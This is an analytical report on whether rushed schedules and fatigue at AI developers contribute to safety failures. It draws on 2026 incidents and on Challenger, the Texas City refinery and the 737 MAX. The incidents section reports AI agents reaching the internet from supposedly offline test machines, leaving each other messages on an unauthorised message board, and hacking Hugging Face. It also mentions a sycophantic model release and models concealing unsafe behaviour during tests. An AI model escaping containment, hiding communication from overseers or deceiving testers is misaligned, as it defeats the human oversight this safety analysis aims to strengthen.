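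Anthropic again blamed human error when it leaked the source code of its AI coding tool. Roy Paz, a security researcher at LayerX, told *Fortune* that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied this (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, 2026). The disagreement matters because James Reason classes a deliberate shortcut as a violation and a forgotten step as an error.

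Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, supported the second explanation. According to ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*, he blamed a manual step that the team should have automated better, and wrote that such mistakes are never an individual's fault. NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering* quotes him adding that the answer was to find "ways to go faster, rather than introducing more process", with more automation and Claude checking the results. Going faster through automation isn't necessarily reckless, since it removes the risk that a tired person will forget a step. But the team had already had a year since the earlier leak to automate its releases.

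These leaks are borderline cases of safety-critical error. Anthropic said that neither exposed customer data, and the model's weights stayed secret. Paz was mainly concerned that the code might help skilled attackers understand Anthropic's systems and get around its safeguards.

Both leaks happened less than two weeks before Anthropic published its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, so some staff may have been unusually busy. The timing is slight evidence at best that workload contributed to the leaks, because different teams probably run the website and Claude Code, and a company that releases products so often will make many of its mistakes shortly before a release.

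### Containment failures discovered in July 2026

Anthropic hired the company Irregular to provide some of its hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the instructions said the models had no internet access. The test machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew they were.

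Anthropic began looking for containment failures on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed one. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a fourth, discovered in August, dated from January. It had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic said the two companies could have prevented the incidents or discovered them sooner by testing every possible route to the internet before starting, watching the logs during the tests, and reviewing transcripts or network records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

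In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But it overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. A misunderstanding between two organisations resembles a bad shift handover, where each side thinks the other has dealt with something. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

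According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble before they understood them. In late May, a team noticed an AI agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board. The on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue.

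A software service used in the tests then failed on July 4, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. OpenAI discovered the wider problem only after another alert on July 19, about eight weeks after the first observation. It wrote that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

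June 27 was a Saturday, and July 5 was the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend. Fewer colleagues may have been at work to connect the alert or the outage with what the other team had seen in May, and the people on call may have been tired. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the hour of the alert, the number of people on duty or how long they had been working. Well-rested staff who didn't know about the May observations could easily have made the same decisions.

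OpenAI asked Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review did not cover the decisions of May and June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff misunderstood the alert, understood it and accepted the risk, or were too busy to investigate.

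### The cases compared

| Case | What went wrong | How long it took to notice | How it came to light | Stated cause | Speed, workload or fatigue named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chains of thought | Scoring code could read about 8% of Mythos Preview's reasoning; two other models also affected | Exact time not given; the error affected three models | Not explained | Wrong settings in a messy codebase | Not for this error; pace and volume for a related backlog of faulty training environments |
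| OpenAI, chains of thought | Graders could read some models' reasoning, including 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Exact time not given; found after the training runs | New detection system run on past training | An accident; Redwood's review gives no further cause | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update | Sycophantic model released despite some testers' misgivings | About three days | Early use and users' feedback | No sycophancy test; too much weight on users' ratings | No |
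| Anthropic, website files | Close to 3,000 unpublished files open to outsiders | Unknown | Outsiders | Human error in configuration | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Around 500,000 lines of source code published | Less than a day | An outsider | Human error in a manual release step | No |
| Anthropic, hacking tests | Test machines mistakenly online | About seven months for the oldest known incident | Search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Misunderstanding with a contractor; missing checks | No |
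| OpenAI, hacking tests | Early observations did not reach the people handling an outage | About eight weeks from the first observation | Security alert | Significance of early signs not understood | No |

Anthropic comes closest to blaming speed for its errors. It said the pace of production caused its backlog of faulty training environments, but did not say that this pace also caused the exposure of the chains of thought.

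David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, cited the July incident as an example of the risks of a fast-moving culture, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. He wants AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that "the occasional and inevitable human error" doesn't lead to disaster. He criticizes the company's culture in general and doesn't identify a particular mistake caused by rushing.

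The AI developers' public accounts do not mention fatigue, but this is weak evidence that it played no part, because it is unclear whether the companies looked for it. When an airliner crashes, investigators routinely reconstruct the crew's sleep and duty over the previous 72 hours. The developers' accounts contain nothing comparable. Both Cherny and Anthropic favour blameless investigations, which look for faults in a system and avoid punishing individuals. This encourages people to admit mistakes, but investigators can stop at "a manual step" without asking why somebody missed the step that day. A company could publish the hours worked before an error without naming anyone, but it might not want to, particularly if it had just received a subpoena about the incident, as OpenAI had in August 2026.

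Fatigue could make someone more likely to forget a release step or dismiss a weekend alert. It explains much less about errors that lasted for months. One tired engineer could have misconfigured a test machine in an evening, but Anthropic and Irregular then had many working days to notice. A missing check explains that delay better than fatigue does.

Mistakes also cause long hours. OpenAI's staff worked late on a Sunday because the GPT-4o update had gone wrong. If a developer's staff worked longest in the weeks with the most reported errors, the developer would need to know when people made each error, as well as when they found it, to tell whether the long hours came first. The 2024 launch of GPT-4o is still the only public case with detailed reports of extreme hours beforehand, and OpenAI disputes that there was an error.

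### Why the cases can't give an error rate

The number of errors that the public hears about depends on four things:

reported errors = opportunities × error rate × share found × share published

Suppose two developers each make the same mistake ten times in 1,000 opportunities. One finds eight of its errors and publishes all eight. The other finds two and publishes one. The first appears to make eight times as many errors because it searches harder and is more open about what it finds.

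The number of opportunities for error is unknown in all of these cases. Anthropic's July search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. Its later search found four in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500 only because the later search covered far more transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely.

Both figures count what models did, so neither measures human error. One wrong setting can affect thousands of runs or none, and the 8% of attempts with exposed reasoning could likewise have come from a handful of coding mistakes. A better denominator would be the number of test environments people set up or scoring programs they wrote.

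Companies also differ in what they reveal. Anthropic accounts for four of the seven cases in the table, partly because it publishes long risk reports. Its two leaks would probably have become public anyway, since outsiders found them, but nobody outside the company could have known that a scorer was reading chains of thought. A clean public record can be misleading. Redwood praised OpenAI, which appeared to have avoided the problem until its own scan found it.

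Each disclosure also prompts more searching. Anthropic found its containment failures because OpenAI had announced one, and Axios reports that Meta disclosed similar incidents in the following weeks. The cluster of announcements in July and August is therefore poor evidence that staff were making more mistakes that summer, especially since Anthropic's incidents went back to January. Much more may remain unpublished. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Nobody has said how many of these involved staff error.

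A developer could estimate its own error rate by auditing a random sample of all its test environments. If it audited 300 and found six with wrong settings, its estimate would be 2%, with a plausible range from about 0.7% to 4.3%. It would need to audit many more to learn whether the rate rises during sprints. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% in normal weeks to 4% in sprints would require about 1,100 environments from each.

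### Explanations other than fatigue

More capable models probably explain much of the rise in containment incidents. An open internet connection does little harm if the model being tested can't use it. Anthropic began running hacking evaluations in February 2025, but its earliest known incident is from January 2026. Staff may have left earlier test machines online without consequence. If so, incidents could become more common without staff making mistakes more often. Greater capability doesn't explain the leaks or the exposed chains of thought.

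Some of the problems were also new. OpenAI had never included sycophancy in its release tests, and the staff who saw agents leaving each other messages had little experience with which to judge how serious this was. People in a new field will miss things even if they have plenty of time. But novelty is a poor excuse for a repeated error. Anthropic had already exposed chains of thought to scoring before it found the larger error, and it had leaked Claude Code's source once before.

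Complicated code has the most direct support as an explanation, because Anthropic reported that messy code had built up over time and caused problems. But it is hard to separate from haste. Code often becomes messy because people are too rushed to tidy it, and engineers who are short of time or sleep are more likely to misread it.

Rapid hiring could explain why information did not reach the right people. Calvin French-Owen, the engineer who described the Codex sprint, wrote that OpenAI had grown from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year, and that such growth makes communication harder. This could be why the observations from late May never reached the leaders handling the July outage. But none of the companies blames hiring, and large organisations with stable staff lose information too. OpenAI could test this explanation by checking how long the people involved had worked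 there and whether they knew whom to tell.

None of these explanations rules out a role for competition. A developer that wants to stay ahead may hire faster, write more code and train more capable models sooner, which could cause errors even if its staff were well rested. The public accounts don't establish this either, because none of them links any of the seven errors to a rival's release or to a deadline that a rival influenced.

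## How organisations under schedule pressure come to accept warning signs

Staff can lower a safety standard without anyone deciding to. A team makes an exception to meet a deadline, nothing goes wrong, and the exception becomes the usual practice. The next exception then looks small because people compare it with what they did last time instead of the original rule. Most of the evidence for this comes from disaster investigations. Two of them also recorded how long people had worked and slept, so it is possible to ask how much tiredness contributed.

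### Drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as taking place within three boundaries. Beyond them, the company goes broke, the staff have more work than they can manage, or there is an accident. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, so both tend to move the work towards the boundary where accidents happen.

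This can happen even when everyone is careful. Written procedures can't cover every situation, and people usually have several tasks at once, so they adapt. Rasmussen pointed out that civil servants can disrupt their own offices by following the rules strictly.

Layers of protection hide how close people are to an accident. An engineer who stops confirming that a sandbox is offline saves half an hour each time, and loses nothing as long as the sandbox is offline anyway. Another team may have stopped reading the network logs for equally good reasons. How much one team can safely skip depends on what the others have skipped, which it usually can't see. Rasmussen found this pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. People in different departments and companies had made separate decisions about the ship's load, passenger numbers, berths and timetable, each trying to save money or time. He argued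 that in such cases, preventing the final mistake would probably only have delayed the accident until another mistake triggered it.

If that is right, a tired person's slip may set off an accident but explain little about why one slip could do so much damage. Fatigue could also speed up the drift, since exhausted people gain more from an easier method, though Rasmussen did not test this.

The model is also a reason to doubt simple remedies. People tend to use up extra safety margin. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, and managers might likewise fill a longer testing window with more work. Safety campaigns help only while someone keeps them going. Rasmussen preferred showing people where the boundary is and letting them practise working near it.

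His picture is closer to a metaphor than a measured theory, because it has no units for the pressures and almost any accident can be redescribed as crossing a boundary. But it does suggest that staff will first neglect the safeguards whose absence nobody notices, which a developer could check.

### Challenger

Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because no disaster has followed them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets.

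Engineers had known for years that gas was eroding the space shuttle's O-rings, although the design allowed for no erosion. They analysed the damage, concluded that enough rubber remained, and kept flying. Each safe return made that much damage part of normal experience, so worse damage on a later flight looked like a modest increase. After gas burned a third of the way through one ring, officials spoke of a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, replied that the erosion was a clue that something was wrong and that nobody could infer safety from it.

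On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned NASA in a teleconference that the O-rings might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. Barkett and colleagues, drawing on Vaughan, explain that launch delays had gradually reversed the burden of proof, so that the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe. In Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe and did not weigh the astronauts' lives against the schedule.

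Thousands of safe launches would have been good evidence of safety, so I think Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as such evidence. But NASA had only 24 safe launches, which, by the same calculation as for clean test runs, rule out only failure rates above about 12%. NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000. The earlier launches had also taken place in warmer weather, so they were even weaker evidence about a launch after a freezing night.

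The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident investigated working hours in unusual detail. Its staff interviewed the participants in the teleconference about the five days before it. Some key managers had hardly slept the night before the teleconference, or had been on duty since very early that day, because of a launch attempt on January 27 that NASA called off. The investigators thought this might have contributed significantly to the atmosphere of the discussion. But the commission deliberately drew no conclusion about how work schedules had affected anyone's judgment, and published the analysis as an appendix.

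That caution seems right. Lack of sleep might help explain why managers stuck to their plan that evening, but it can't explain why NASA had accepted damaged O-rings for years.

The appendix also covers Morton Thiokol and Lockheed, the contractors that prepared shuttles at Kennedy Space Center. Both required a director's approval before anyone worked more than 20 hours of overtime in a week, but their employees exceeded that limit almost 3,000 times in about four months. One team leader worked 96.5 hours in one week and 94 in the next, and an electrician worked 50 night shifts in a row. Managers could easily miss this because they looked at averages. Average overtime of 20% suggests a 48-hour week, but a minority of employees worked most of the extreme weeks. Nobody monitored overtime as a safety risk, and a Lockheed manager said that most of it was voluntary. Directors may have approved many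 of these weeks, but thousands of exceptions suggest that limits on working hours can drift like any other safety standard.

The commission concluded that work at the launch site had not contributed to the loss of Challenger, but fatigue had nearly caused a different accident there three weeks earlier. On January 6, control room operators who were 11 hours into their third 12-hour night shift misread error messages and accidentally drained 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from another shuttle's fuel tank. Nobody realised what had happened until the countdown stopped with 31 seconds left, and it stopped only because the lost oxygen had made an engine temperature reading too low. Lockheed's investigation named fatigue as a major factor, along with a badly designed display, poor communication, and too little training and staff. This incident is much more direct evidence of a fatigue-related error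 than anything known about the decision to launch Challenger.

### The Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. For three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a tower without letting any out. The tower overflowed, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives fatigue more weight than the Challenger investigation did. The operator at the control board had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. He had slept five to six hours a night, about an hour and a half less than usual, and the Board calculated his total sleep debt at 43.5 hours. Three colleagues had worked 31, 33 and 37 days without a day off. BP expected operators to work this schedule during maintenance. It had no fatigue policy, and its union contract set minimum weekly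 hours but no maximum.

The Board concluded that the operators were likely to have been tired and that tiredness had affected what they did, and it called fatigue a likely contributing factor. The work records strongly support the first conclusion. For the second, the Board relied partly on the crew's repeated attempts to lower the pressure in the tower without asking what was raising it. Tired people often fixate on one symptom in this way.

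A rested crew might also have fixated on the pressure. Shortly before the explosion, the gauge showed about 8 feet of liquid and a falling level, but the tower held 158 feet. A backup alarm had failed, and the control system displayed the flow into and out of the unit on separate screens. The night shift had left a vague note, and the operator believed he had been told not to send liquid to the storage tanks. A supervisor who phoned in also concentrated on the pressure and suggested opening another valve to relieve it. Bad information alone may therefore have caused the fixation, although the supervisor may have been tired too.

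The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) reported that the tower's liquid level had been abnormally high in almost all start-ups since 2000. Operators departed from the procedure and overfilled the tower to avoid damaging a furnace, and BP investigated none of these start-ups. This is as clear a case of normalised deviance as the O-rings. The practice began years before the 29 days of long shifts, so those shifts can't have caused it.

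Competition affected the control room mainly by reducing the number of staff. In 1994 Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery before merging with BP, calculated that cutting 18% of the workforce at Texas City and another refinery, to match the leanest quarter of its competitors, would save at least $22 million. In 1999 BP ordered a 25% cut in fixed costs, and the refinery went from two control board operators in that area to one. It later gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. BP estimated that running all three units normally took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, which left little time for a start-up. Internal reviews had recommended a second operator for start-ups, but managers didn't provide one that day.

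Managers had also received many explicit warnings. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months". This suggests that standards can slip even when people notice. BP responded mostly by trying to prevent falls and vehicle accidents, and its executives relied too much on injury statistics, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

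### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Of the three cases, this one is most clearly linked to competition with a rival. When Airbus announced the fuel-efficient A320neo, Boeing chose to put larger engines on its existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane. Congressional investigators found "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the Airbus plane, according to The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes*.

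The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing at first intended it only for rare situations, then gave it more control over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor. Barkett and colleagues note that each change was assessed and judged acceptable. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

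Boeing also argued from past success. According to Kroll and colleagues, it told regulators that the system had worked well on a military tanker, although the version on the MAX differed in important ways. This resembles NASA's mistake of judging a cold launch by warmer ones.

Other decisions were more deliberate than "drift" implies. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing talked airlines out of simulator training for MAX pilots because such training threatened the plane's profitability. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote of simulator training that the company "will not allow that to happen". Boeing gave his team an award after the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provisionally accepted training without a simulator. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX*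 (2020) reports that FAA managers also overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

The airline also missed a warning. The day before the first crash, MCAS misfired on the same plane. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would stop it. The captain reported several fault messages afterwards but did not mention the switches, so the next crew didn't know about them. OpenAI's unconnected warnings of 2026 were similar.

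The committee found schedule pressure among the staff responsible for flight simulators. In 2018 one employee wrote that the schedule had left no time for corrections, and another complained that managers were pressing on "regardless of the danger". They wrote these messages about a year or more after the FAA certified the MAX, so the messages can't explain the design of MCAS. Boeing later said all the simulators worked properly.

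The committee named design flaws, faulty assumptions about how pilots would react, and management failures at Boeing and the FAA as the main causes. Fatigue was not among them. Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory that built the planes, warned Boeing in June 2018 that its workers were exhausted, and later testified to the committee. But his warning was about assembly, and the MCAS flaw was in the design. The crashes are therefore good evidence that rivalry can weaken safety, but not that it does so through fatigue.

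### Whether such accidents are avoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee (interactive complexity) and failures spread before anyone can stop them (tight coupling). The best-known example is the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to think it had closed. They also concluded from other instruments that the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply when the reactor badly needed more. The accident began at about 4 a.m., when people are least alert, but a rested crew would have had the same misleading instruments.

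If Perrow is right, adding safeguards can make matters worse, because each one adds complexity. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few accidents. Their examples included air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where planes land in quick succession on a short, moving deck. They attributed the good records to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to defer to expertise over seniority. On a carrier, for example, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing.

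Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, which looked like high reliability, but Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, the military turned an extra radar towards Cuba for earlier warning. Its operators reported a missile heading for Florida, because someone had run a test tape just as a satellite came into view. Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better.

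Research on high-reliability organisations has a selection problem, since an organisation picked for its good record may partly have been lucky. Aircraft carrier crews also don't have to introduce a new kind of aircraft every few months before a rival does. They commonly work very long days, so a carrier's good record is no evidence that reliable work depends on short hours.

AI developers only partly match Perrow's description. Models interact with other software in ways that surprise their makers, and an agent that escapes a sandbox can act faster than anyone can respond. But a developer can stop a training run for weeks, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done, whereas a reactor stays dangerously hot after operators shut it down. Spare time and the authority to stop work should therefore help AI developers more than they help reactor operators.

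### Drift at AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms of drift are already at work in AI development. In their account, pressure to release products makes safety work look like an obstacle, and people treat past success as proof of safety. Information about risks stays within one part of the organisation, which Vaughan called structural secrecy, and outside oversight loses its independence.

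Their evidence for the four is uneven. For the pressure to release, they mostly cite theories of technology races and other scholars' arguments, and no records of how schedules changed. Their argument about past success is more convincing. When a developer releases a model without a disaster, both the model and the tests it passed seem vindicated, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one. But the next model can do things its predecessor couldn't, so the earlier success is a poor guide to its safety, as Anthropic learned from training environments it had checked only with weaker models.

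The evidence cited for structural secrecy is largely the public resignations of safety researchers. The warnings that OpenAI failed to connect are better evidence, because the company acknowledged what its staff did and didn't know.

The strongest case is that oversight is weak. Developers write their own safety policies, test their own models against them, and decide what to do about the results. It is less clear that oversight is eroding, since AI developers never had a regulator as powerful as the FAA. In Axios, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the company was working on a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents but did not yet have one.

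A more basic objection is that Barkett and colleagues chose cases that had ended in disaster. Suppose that 80% of organisations under schedule pressure let some standard slip, and that this has no effect on whether they have a disaster. Someone who studied three disasters would still find slipping standards in all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies, which found normalised deviance in every industry it covered. That doesn't answer the objection, because researchers who set out to study normalised deviance will look where they expect to find it.

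After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, an independent panel found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of the company's American refineries, but only Texas City had suffered a disaster on that scale.

Barkett and colleagues accept that what they describe is also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish learning from drifting standards, they propose looking at when a developer changes its safety policy. Changes should follow new information about safety if the developer is learning. If its standards are drifting, changes should follow competitors' moves, and the rules should become looser over time.

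Policy changes so far have gone in both directions. Anthropic cited competition, among other reasons, when it gave up its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026. OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face breach, which suggests it learned from the incident. The test is hard to run because the leading developers release models so often that almost any policy change will come within weeks of a rival's launch. Researchers would need to ask people who didn't know the dates to judge whether each change made the policy stricter or looser, then check whether the looser ones came unusually soon after a rival's release.

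Departures from the standard are also harder to define in AI than they were at NASA. The O-ring design allowed no erosion, and engineers could measure how much had occurred. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) points out that AI safety lacks the accident statistics and well-defined failure modes that aviation relies on, and that a model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test. Nobody knows exactly where the boundary lies, so Rasmussen's advice to show it to people is hard to follow. Outside checks could help, but in a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication or audit of its main claim. The sample was tiny, one person did the coding, and research papers are not release decisions, so the result is weak evidence of how developers check their own models.

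AI developers have one advantage over NASA and Boeing in that many of their staff already worry about this kind of failure. Barkett and colleagues argue that this awareness won't prevent drift if the organisation's structure stays the same, though they concede this is hard to verify.

### What people said when they resigned

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sam Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

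Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to Axios, he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He was giving his personal view, not the company's official reply.

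The following month, David Robinson complained that OpenAI sprints from launch to launch, and the company replied that it slows down when it needs to.

These statements deserve some weight because all three knew the companies from the inside and two were senior. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of the staff, and colleagues who thought the precautions adequate had much less reason to say so publicly. OpenAI's reply to Robinson is easier to check than most such replies, because the company did delay Astra.

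Leike and Coxon also describe leaders knowingly accepting risk, which differs from normalised deviance. Leike objected to priorities that he had openly argued about with OpenAI's leaders, and Coxon's use of the word gambling implies that the gamblers know there is a risk. If they are right, showing the companies' leaders that standards have slipped may not change much. Robinson's complaint about overconfidence is closer to Vaughan's theory. Barkett and colleagues write that several other former employees describe standards eroding as successive releases passed without visible harm. They suggest comparing such accounts with the dates of policy changes and rivals' launches. It would also help to interview people who stayed and ask which checks they skip now that they would not have skipped two years ago.

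## Which limits on hours and schedules reduce errors

Limits on working hours can prevent the most extreme weeks, but they don't give a team more days to test a model or fewer transcripts to read. That takes more staff, later release dates or less work. No AI developer appears to have published error rates with and without any of these remedies, so the evidence comes mostly from other industries and from developers' accounts of their own changes.

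### A 90-hour week under three sets of rules

American nuclear plants have some of the most detailed limits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Work hours* limits operators, maintenance workers and security guards to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48, and 72 in any seven days. They must normally get ten hours off between shifts and a 34-hour break in any nine days. A plant must also either give them a minimum number of days off or keep each person's average at or below 54 hours a week over up to six weeks.

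The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative limitations* (2012) caps American airline pilots' flight duty at 60 hours in any seven days and 190 hours in any 28 days. Flight duty includes preparation and waiting between flights as well as flying.

The European Union's *Directive 2003/88/EC* (2003) applies to almost every kind of work. It limits the average working week to 48 hours, but countries may let employers calculate the average over four months. Workers are also entitled to 11 consecutive hours of rest a day and, normally, 35 consecutive hours of rest a week.

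Some staff at AI developers have described working about 90 hours a week during sprints. A tester who spread 90 hours evenly over seven days would work a little under 13 hours a day, including breaks.

| Rules | Result for this 90-hour week |
|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Within the 24-hour and 48-hour limits, but 18 hours over the weekly limit |
| US airlines | 30 hours over the weekly limit |
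| European Union | Possibly legal, if other weeks are shorter and the country lets employers spread weekly rest over a fortnight |

The European directive's 48-hour limit is an average, so a single week can be much longer. The required 11 hours of daily rest leave 13 hours for work, or 91 hours over seven days. If the tester averaged 45 hours in the other 16 weeks of a 17-week period, the overall average would be just under 48. National laws can be stricter than the directive.

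How the hours fall within the week matters too. If the tester took one day off and worked 15 hours on each of the other six, the weekly total would be the same, but only nine hours would remain between shifts for travel, meals and sleep. That would break the daily rest rules for nuclear plants and in the European Union. The engineers who worked until 4 a.m. deploying OpenAI's Codex and returned for an 8 a.m. announcement had at most four hours off. A daily rest rule would have prevented that night's lost sleep, but a limit on average hours might not have.

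European law also has exceptions that could cover much of the work at an AI developer. Countries may exempt people who set their own hours, such as executives with independent decision-making powers. They may also relax the rest rules for research and development if workers get equivalent rest later. And they may let individuals agree to average more than 48 hours a week if employers keep records and don't punish anyone who refuses. However, some workers may be afraid to refuse if performance reviews can lead to sudden layoffs.

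The airline rule applies even to pilots who are willing to work longer. An airline may not schedule a pilot beyond the limit, and the pilot may not accept such an assignment. A similar rule would change a lot at AI developers, where many people say they choose their long hours.

The nuclear rules allow longer hours when work is heaviest. During the first 60 days of an outage, when a plant shuts down for refuelling or repairs, the 54-hour average does not apply to most staff. Operators must still have three days off in every 15, so someone on 12-hour shifts could average about 67 hours a week. The limits on hours worked in any 24 hours, 48 hours or seven days still apply unless the plant grants a waiver. Each year the plant must review everyone who received more than one waiver and consider whether it has enough staff. Exceptions became routine among the space shuttle contractors, and a developer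 could copy this review to prevent that.

These rules are better evidence of what regulators thought prudent than of how many errors they prevent. *Fatigue in Aviation* traces the first limit on flying hours to 1933, when an American medical association recommended cutting the monthly maximum from 110 hours to 85. Critics point out that modern limits vary widely between countries and lack a basis in current fatigue science. Risk rises gradually with fatigue, so it differs little between a pilot's 60th hour and the 61st. The physician trials test the effect on errors more directly, and they suggest that shorter hours can fail to reduce errors if the remaining staff have to work faster.

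### Handovers and hidden hours

Shorter shifts also mean more handovers. Covering a long evaluation around the clock requires two handovers a day with 12-hour shifts and three with 8-hour shifts. At each one, somebody could fail to mention that a monitor is faulty or that an agent has behaved strangely. The nuclear rules let plants leave handover time out of their calculations of hours worked, so nobody has to rush a handover to stay within the limits. This is sensible, but it means people can work somewhat longer than their recorded hours.

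Work outside the office is harder to count. When nuclear plants count work hours, they may leave out unscheduled phone calls at home if the calls total no more than about 30 minutes in a break between shifts. That probably works for operators, who can't run a reactor from home. An AI researcher can start a training run, read transcripts and direct coding agents from almost anywhere. If a cap on hours led people to do this work without recording it, managers would know less than before about who was tired.

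A developer can reduce the incentive to hide hours by postponing the deadline when it caps working hours. Suppose a project needs 480 hours from each person over eight weeks, or 60 hours a week. If managers impose a 50-hour limit and keep the deadline, each person has 80 hours of work left over. Managers must then cut that work or assign it to other people, or employees will have to do it in unreported hours.

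### Managing fatigue as a hazard

A fatigue risk management system is a programme that measures and manages fatigue as a hazard instead of relying only on hour limits. An employer might use software to predict which shifts will leave people tired, check how much they have slept, and investigate whether fatigue contributed to mistakes. It can then lower the risk without changing anyone's hours. For example, a developer could let a tester who had slept four hours write up notes but ask someone else to confirm that a sandbox is offline.

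*How effective are Fatigue Risk Management Systems (FRMS)?* (Sprajcer, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 231 documents and found only five that evaluated a whole programme. Only two of the five programmes clearly included a risk assessment, arguably the most important part. The review concluded that these systems are likely to work, largely because separate studies support individual components, such as software that predicts fatigue from work schedules.

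The five evaluations are encouraging but weak. In Australia, researchers randomly assigned some fire stations to a fatigue programme, and firefighters at those stations reported better sleep and less daytime sleepiness. Nurses in a surgical intensive care unit also reported less fatigue after a programme began, but neither result shows that staff made fewer errors.

In a study of professional drivers in Canada and the United States, the drivers slept better after their employers introduced a programme, according to both wrist sensors and their own reports. They also had fewer accidents, near misses and other safety events. But the study compared the same workforce before and after the programme, so other changes could have contributed.

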